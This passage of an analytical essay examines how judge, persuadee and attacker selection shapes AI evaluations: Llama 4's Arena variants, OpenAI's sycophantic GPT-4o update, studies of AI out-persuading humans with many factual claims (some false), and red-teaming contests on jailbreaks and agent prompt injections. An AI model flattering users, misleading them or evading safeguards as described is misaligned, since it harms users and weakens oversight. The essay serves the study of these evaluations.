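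In the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes, Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. The 2024 evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model usually has the information it needs to answer correctly.

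### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also exploit judges' preferences by making several versions of a model and keeping the one judges like best. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced by Willison (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that was different from the version people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its policies. The downloadable version then scored below several older models.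 Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page still puts it 15th of 101 on a general capability index at release, so it wasn't a weak model for its time.

Meta said it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't explicitly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

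*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month as the launch, argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before the release, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Companies could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

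A variant can get the highest of many scores through luck or because voters prefer it. Luck matters little once there are enough votes. With 3,000 votes each, scores have a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would look about 14 points better than it is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points, an advantage that shrinks as new votes come in.

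*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested much larger gains in simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. That is a fair criticism of the figures, but real variants do differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above their average, and new votes won't remove that lead.

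The researchers also tried this on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to explain by chance alone.

LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is true if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. The disagreement is about whether those voters' preferences represent other people's.

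Training on Arena data may produce similarly narrow gains. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have judged the model.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

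### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse.

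Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Some expert testers, experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, said something felt slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

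The company launched the update because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day. In an earlier post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

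OpenAI later called the launch decision wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. The user test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it again in a trial. The case doesn't prove that experts should overrule users, because the testers' warning was vague and OpenAI doesn't report how often such warnings are false alarms. But the testers were comparing the model with a standard of behaviour as well as deciding whether they liked it.

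### Changing the judges after tuning

Developers can check for this problem by recruiting some judges from the people the system is meant to serve and not using their judgments to train or select it. New judges from the original pool would have the same tastes and blind spots.

The difference can be large even when nobody cheats. In the earlier example, a company picks the best of 27 variants and gains 40 points over their average, enough to win 56% of contests against a typical variant. With another pool of judges, the expected lead depends on how closely the two pools agree about the variants. If their ratings vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.25, the expected lead is 10 points, or a 51% win rate. If the ratings are unrelated, the expected lead is zero, and if the pools have opposite tastes, the chosen variant will probably do worse than the average rejected variant.

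## Who is being persuaded, and by whom, in persuasion studies

Persuasion studies measure changes of opinion, so a study of easily swayed people will report a larger effect than a study of stubborn ones. If the study also claims that AI persuades better than people do, that result depends on which people the AI was compared with.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that second choice in their 2026 experiments. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, whom they recruited through Prolific and paid about £12 an hour. The persuadees were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions, and the fourth measured donations.

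### The people the AI had to beat

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world debating champions. The table gives their results on the policy questions, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Opinion shift against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
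| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
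| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; about £10 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were about the top 10% of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds to change people's minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted to choose the ten policy questions. The bonus for each conversation was proportional to the persuader's effect, and matching the AI's effect would have earned £15.

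The classes differ in talent, pay and practice at once, so the table can't show which of these matters most. Pay alone clearly doesn't determine how well they persuade, since the canvassers earned almost six times the tournament winners' hourly rate but did about equally well.

Talent probably doesn't explain all of the tournament winners' advantage over random laypeople either. Persuaders within a class differed little in true ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the tournament entrants varied by that much, then even if the tournament had selected the most able tenth, they would have been only about 1.2 points better than average. The winners did 2.5 points better than the random laypeople, so practice and larger rewards may also have contributed.

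No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, was 4.0 points below it. These estimates assume that people resemble the rest of their group unless there is good evidence otherwise, which makes a rare, exceptional persuader hard to detect. Without that assumption, 3 of 318 estimates were above the AI's by a nominally significant margin, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every persuader had equalled the AI.

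### Coaching, and an AI slowed to human speed

During the coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They spent two four-hour sessions on this and then tried again.

The debaters in the coaching experiment wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance. The AI's leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points in the table are not directly comparable, because the first uses the AI's average over three experiments and the second uses only its result in the coaching experiment. When the AI is compared with debaters in the same experiment, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that fall came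 from the debaters' improvement and the rest from a slightly weaker result for the AI.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held some of its conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), which is good evidence that the two were tied to within about two points.

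The two sides were still unequal in some ways. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted 6.4 turns on average, against 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI sent more messages. The interface also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. Real campaigners can prepare passages, which might give them some of the speed the debaters lacked.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much they persuaded. But the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI while making only four or five claims, so human persuaders seem to persuade more per claim. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Persuadees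 were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false.

### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers to get persuadees to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as before.

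Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, but the share of people who gave anything was also 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

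Because people gave real money, this result is harder to dismiss as polite agreement. But the stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type. Much of what they had learned from thousands of conversations was probably about tone of voice, timing and reading faces, which they had little chance to use in text. The experiment shows that the AI is the better fundraiser in a short text chat. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a street team would need a test in which the canvassers work face to face.

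Success at changing opinions doesn't guarantee success at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information work less well for political action. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to use facts about what a gift achieves, an approach that had worked in the earlier study.

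### How far people move and whether AI wins

Changing the persuadees can change the size of an effect without changing whether AI or people are more persuasive. Suppose a more stubborn group moved half as far, whether an AI or a person was talking to them. The AI's effect would fall from 12.9 points to about 6.5, and the debaters' from 8.3 to about 4.2. The AI would still be ahead, by 2.3 points instead of 4.6. To reverse the result, the change of persuadees would have to affect the AI and the debaters differently.

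Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such differences by dividing their persuadees in 14 ways, including by demographics, politics and psychology. This produced 49 groups, and the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Two characteristics reliably changed its size:

| Persuadees | AI's lead over human persuaders |
|---|---|
| Agreed less with the policy beforehand | 8.7 |
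| Agreed more with the policy beforehand | 3.7 |
| Knew less about the issue | 7.0 |
| Knew more about the issue | 5.4 |

The first difference may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since someone who already rates a policy at 85 can move up by only 15 points. But the AI also won over more opponents. Among people who started out against a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

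Knowledge has a small effect, and the participants were not specialists. People who know more about housing policy than most Prolific participants may still know far less than a planning officer. The lead therefore seems robust among many kinds of online participants, but its size among experts in the subject is still unknown.

People's experience with a persuader can matter more than their background. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another Prolific worker. They learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer.

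When the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, GPT-5 changed people's answers 90% of the time and human advisers did so 51% of the time. When the adviser had been right in only two, the figures were 55% and 45%. A better record raised the AI's lead from about 10 points to 39. Each of the four groups had only 53 to 77 people, so those leads are approximate, but the difference between them was statistically reliable.

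The human advisers were a weak comparison group. They had no special knowledge of the questions and often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. In 9.1% of conversations they did not argue for their answer at all, though that can explain only a few points of the gap. Their explanations of correct answers may also have been poor enough to cancel the benefit of being right.

### Why earlier studies found no advantage

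The 2026 results look very different from those in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, in which Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found an average difference between AI and people of g = 0.02 in the AI's favour, where g measures the gap in standard deviations. The difference was not statistically significant, and would be 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30.

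The results varied widely around the average, and sampling error does not explain about 76% of that variation, so the studies were probably not measuring one common effect. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by the AI model, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. No factor was significant alone. Together the three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but a model with several adjustable terms can fit only 12 results well by luck.

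Older models are part of the explanation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Those five also used single messages of under 200 words, too short to hold the many claims that later gave AI its lead. Two of the five measured how effective people thought a message was, rather than whether it changed their minds.

Differences among the persuadees are a less likely explanation, because nine of the 12 results came from Prolific participants and the other three from similar online sources. For the same reason, the meta-analysis can't show how people outside such panels would have responded.

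*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), provides the best evidence that newer models changed how AI compares with human persuaders. In August 2025, they compared chatbots with a human advocate's video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video raised the share of Prolific participants who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference with an older model.

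The AI was compared with something easy to beat, since a video of 30 to 60 seconds can't answer objections, while the chats typically lasted seven turns. But that was also true of the earlier study, so the format doesn't easily explain why the newer models did better. The instructions to the AI also mattered. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its average effect on two issues from 17.1 points to 12.7, although it made the other three models slightly more persuasive.

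### Persuadees with money at stake

In most of these studies, people lose nothing by being persuaded. But in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either another Prolific worker or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

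| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, that fell to 55.1%, even though people were paid for accuracy. The meta-analysis includes this experiment, so the two sources are not independent. Its finding of a tie between AI and human persuaders averages results like this one with others in which the human persuaders did better.

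Even with the incentives, the human persuaders weren't strong opponents. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's overall lead was not statistically significant, but the researchers compared it with the people from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four by the tenth. A one-question quiz would therefore have made Claude look far stronger than the ten-question quiz did. The fall was concentrated in questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People followed Claude less often after they had stayed confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, but the same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

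### Who is easier to persuade

Across the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, undergraduates who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers before talking to the AI, but they were no harder to talk out of them. Self-rated expertise is a rough measure, and hardly any of the students were advanced. Confidence in a particular answer protected students more than self-rated expertise did. When they had no information about the AI's record, students were much more likely to resist if they were already sure of a correct answer.

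Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, also resisted more. The AI's success fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found the opposite. They followed 770 people through four conversations each with one of four leading models, on topics such as climate change and misinformation. The people whose opinions changed more tended to have a higher need for cognition, to trust language models more, and to be more agreeable and extraverted.

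The two results may both be right, because the studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers to questions with a correct solution, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much their opinions had changed. Someone who enjoys thinking may spot a flawed argument about physics and also be more willing to say that a conversation about climate change was enlightening. The samples also differed. Jones and colleagues studied American undergraduates, while Carrillo and colleagues studied adults chosen to resemble the Italian population, according to *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes the data.

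The title of Carrillo and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. Finding that some people are more susceptible doesn't establish that only they can be persuaded, and the AI's lead in nearly all the groups tested by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence against such a sharp division. The 770-person study also had no human persuaders, so it helps predict who will change their views but not whether a person would have changed them more.

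People don't necessarily become more cautious after bad advice. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students didn't find out whether it had been right. In the fifth, when students had been unsure of their answers, it changed them 89% of the time, about as often as an AI that had been right every time (90%). When students had been confident and correct, the always-wrong AI still changed their answers 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

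Telling students the correct answers after each conversation lowered the always-wrong AI's success on the confident questions to 21% and raised the always-right AI's to 67%. The students weren't paid for accuracy, so they may have had little reason to check the advice. Even so, a study without feedback measures people who can't easily learn that a persuader is unreliable, and the same is true of someone asking a chatbot about history or politics.

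### Warnings and lessons about AI

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48%. Saying which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection. The warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

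Orchinik and Rand didn't include human persuaders, so it is uncertain how a warning would affect AI's lead over people. If a warning cut the AI's 12.9-point effect in the policy experiments by 48% and didn't change how people respond to a human, the AI's effect would fall to 6.7 points, below the debaters' 8.3. But Orchinik and Rand also expressed their result as a reduction of 2.1 points, and subtracting that would leave the AI ahead at 10.8. Persuadees who didn't know whether they were talking to an AI might also become warier of everyone. Only an experiment with warned and unwarned persuadees, and with both human and AI persuaders, could settle the question.

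A broader lesson also seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of 274 Prolific participants a 15-minute tutorial in which they played a language model in training. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel.

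The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of the trained ones would be. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and the data are compatible with anything from a tiny benefit to a halving of the share persuaded. Participants knew that nobody would take their money.

Higher AI literacy doesn't seem to be why the tutorial worked. The tutorial raised people's scores on a literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. It also included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so it may have worked partly as a warning. That would fit Orchinik and Rand's result, because their participants learned almost nothing about how AI works. The knowledge that helps people resist persuasion may be that the other side has a motive.

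Testing persuasion on AI models instead of people can give a misleading result. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time in OpenAI's version of the money-begging task, which uses a model as the target. In their own version, 32.4% of the untrained people paid.

### Paid readers

A common objection to all these experiments is that they pay people to read what the AI writes. Outside a study, many would close a stranger's 294-word message about rail policy. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

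This limits what the 12.9 points can mean for public opinion. If one person in ten would have such a conversation, and the others didn't change their opinions, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points. The same limitation could erase the AI's lead over the debaters only if people abandon AI conversations more often than human ones. Assuming again that people who don't complete a conversation don't change their opinions, the AI would stay ahead unless its share of completed conversations fell below about 64% of the debaters' share.

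In two of the policy experiments, people paired with the AI were less likely to drop out before the final questions, and the AI kept its lead when the researchers accounted for this difference. Long waits for human replies may have helped the AI. But participants expected payment at the end, so the dropout rates don't show what volunteers or annoyed voters would do.

### Guessing what the researchers want

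Participants might also report a change of mind because they think the researchers hope for one. Someone who rates a policy, hears one-sided arguments for it and then rates it again can easily guess the study's purpose. A control group that chats about something neutral doesn't remove this problem, because its members hear no persuasive arguments to go along with.

Some evidence suggests that participants don't just give researchers the results they want. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling participants the hypothesis didn't change the results of experiments with over 12,000 people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and only 22.3% of the shoppers noticed any bias. Those who didn't notice are unlikely to have chosen a product just to please the researchers.

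Telling people an answer without a conversation gives an idea of how many simply defer. When Jones and colleagues replaced the AI conversation with one line naming the supposedly correct answer, 17% of students switched to it, compared with 42% after a conversation. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from something in the conversation other than the recommendation itself.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that nearly all studies measure opinions immediately after the persuasion attempt. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their study, 2,782 of whom rated the policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant.

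Politeness towards a researcher should not last for months, so some of the original change was probably genuine. The 11 points that did not last could have been real changes that faded or answers that were never sincere, and the follow-up can't show which. Participants guessing the wanted answer should also inflate the results of human persuaders, so the AI's lead over them is more reliable than its total effect. Guessing would favour the AI only if its 37 claims for one side made the wanted answer more obvious than the human persuaders' four or five did. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

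### When the other side can answer

In the policy experiments, only the persuadee argued back. Political campaigns have opponents, and a person who hears both sides may end up near where they began. If persuasive effects simply added up, the effects of two opposing AIs would cancel out, while an AI facing an elite debater would shift opinion by about 4.6 points. That lead over the debater would then be a better guide to a contested campaign than the AI's unopposed effect of 12.9 points.

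The effects may not simply add up, because an opponent can attack the AI's claims as well as make new ones. The AI relies on making many claims, and the people it tried to persuade were poor at noticing false ones. A competent opponent could point these out, much as the correct answers did for the students who had followed an unreliable adviser. But a debater who needs 95 seconds to write 54 words could not rebut 37 claims in 14 minutes.

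Researchers can add an opponent to the conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and included a second AI agent that argued against the persuader. A study could test AI's lead over people in a similar way by giving each persuadee a human and an AI persuader on opposite sides, and swapping the sides between conversations. Persuadees would then hear a reply to each case before giving their final rating.

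## Who attacks and who labels harm in red-teaming

The question in red-teaming is often whether anyone can break the system, so the best tester matters more than the average one and can decide the result alone. A safeguard that stops 999 people out of 1,000 has still failed if the thousandth publishes the method. Similarly, one good judge is enough to refute the claim that nobody can tell a machine from a person. In a persuasion study, by contrast, one unusually suggestible person hardly changes the average.

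### The chance that someone succeeds

If the testers' chances of success are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that every tester fails is the product of their individual chances of failing, if those chances are independent. Suppose 100 lay testers each have a 0.1% chance of breaking a system. The chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. If one expert with a 40% chance joins them, the chance that everyone fails drops to 90.5% × 60%, or about 54%, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 46%, although the average tester's chance is only 0.5%. Adding about 510 lay testers instead of the expert would have the same effect.

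The formula assumes independence, meaning that one tester's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But testers who have read the same forum may all try the same ideas. In the extreme case, the 100 lay testers all succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds is 0.1%, the same as for one tester alone. Testers who build on each other's partial progress can do better than the formula predicts.

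The same formula applies to repeated attempts by one person. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. But these rates come from a benchmark of prepared attacks, and one person's attempts may not be independent, because someone with no good ideas can fail 50 times for the same reason.

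### Crowd workers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 people in the United States, nearly all recruited through Mechanical Turk, tried to get the company's models to say harmful things. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and 17 people from Upwork earned $20 an hour. The recruits made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

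About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful answers. Some of the attacks came from workers who reused one template with small changes, which let them earn more quickly under piece-rate pay.

This unevenness did little harm to the study's main purpose of comparing models. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, and their main results held up when they controlled for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. A crowd can therefore show which of two models is easier to break, but not how either would do against a skilled attacker. Anthropic's staff informally tested the models and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The researchers also saw no attacks involving code, although the models had learned some programming.

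### An invited bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic later offered much larger rewards for a harder task. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters meant to stop a model from giving out dangerous scientific information. They wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field.

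The organisers invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part. Over two months, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the programme paid out $95,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The most successful tester got answers to six of the ten questions, by the stricter of two standards for a detailed answer.

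In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

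The two exercises tested different systems. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it impractical. Anthropic had since reworked the filters, and the version it described when the challenge opened raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The questions, feedback and testers also differed.

Chance alone might explain the different outcomes. In the public challenge, 339 people got past at least one question, and one entrant found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 active bounty testers had also had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, the probability that none would succeed was 58%. The same calculation based on hours instead of people gives 28%. Neither figure is low enough to show that the prototype was harder to break.

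The success rate in the public challenge also depends on who counts as a tester. Four successes are 1.2% of the 339 people Anthropic counts as jailbreakers, but 0.03% of the 13,960 users who tried the system. The smaller group better represents skilled attackers, though Anthropic selected it based on who had already had some success.

If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second exercise with no complete successes. It announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the late successes could be due to the money, the extra time or both.

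### Prize competitions

Public competitions attract more people and usually test many models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to get AI agents, which can use tools such as email, to break their own rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller competition in which participants also had to hide the attack from the agent's user.

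| Exercise | Testers | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers, 2022 | 324 | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Testers rated about 35% of 38,961 attacks successful |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | About 183 active | Up to $15,000 a report; $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | 339 who passed a question, of 13,960 users | $55,000 paid | Four answered every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
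| Agent competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts; all 22 models broken |
| Agent competition, published in 2026 | 464 | $40,000 in prizes | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts; all 13 models broken |

The rows differ in task, model and definition of success, so the table can't show which kind of tester is best. The crowd workers in the first row faced older models, had an easier target and marked their own work, so their 35% doesn't show that they were ten times as good as the competitors, who succeeded in a little over 3% of attempts.

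Success was also concentrated in the competitions. Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 people in the 2025 event. In the smaller competition, the top 50 participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. One person submitted every attack in a family of 63 similar ones, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the competition might have missed the most widely effective weakness it found, although someone else might have discovered it.

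A low success rate per attempt can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in that competition, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but they still broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For someone who needs an agent never to leak a file, the 13 scenarios matter more than the 0.5%.

The best testers are hard to predict. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original competition site was a lawyer from Melbourne. An organiser who invited only computer scientists would have missed this person. A record of success is better evidence of skill than a profession, as it is for interrogators in a Turing test.

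The languages testers speak can also affect the results. At a 2026 challenge in Singapore, testers tried to get an AI to reveal protected words. IMDA (2026), the country's media and communications agency, reports that the first success took 1.09 hours in English and was instant in Khmer. This is a single comparison, but a team without a Khmer speaker could have reported that the first success took just over an hour.

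The instructions organisers give testers may also change the result. Feffer and colleagues rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's in 2022, and gave them to an AI attacker that made 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm. The separate effects of length, examples and definitions are uncertain because all three varied together across only five original texts. The researchers also didn't test whether people respond in the same way.

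### Deciding whether an output is harmful

An attack counts as a success only if a person or program judges the output harmful. In a large exercise, even rare labelling errors can determine whether anyone appears to have broken the system. If a labeller marks 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, 1,000 failed attacks have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Labellers can also hide a successful attack by marking a harmful output as harmless.

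Competitions therefore combine several kinds of label. In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios an AI model scored whether the reply hid this from the user. In the spring 2025 event, AI models gave the first verdict and government experts could review appeals. Appeals were more likely to correct wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones, because testers had no reason to appeal a verdict in their favor.

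Testers with money at stake also learn what the grader rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the bounty mostly relied on exploiting the grading method instead of defeating the filters. Many of the answers in those reports were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants in the smaller competition could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, so their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

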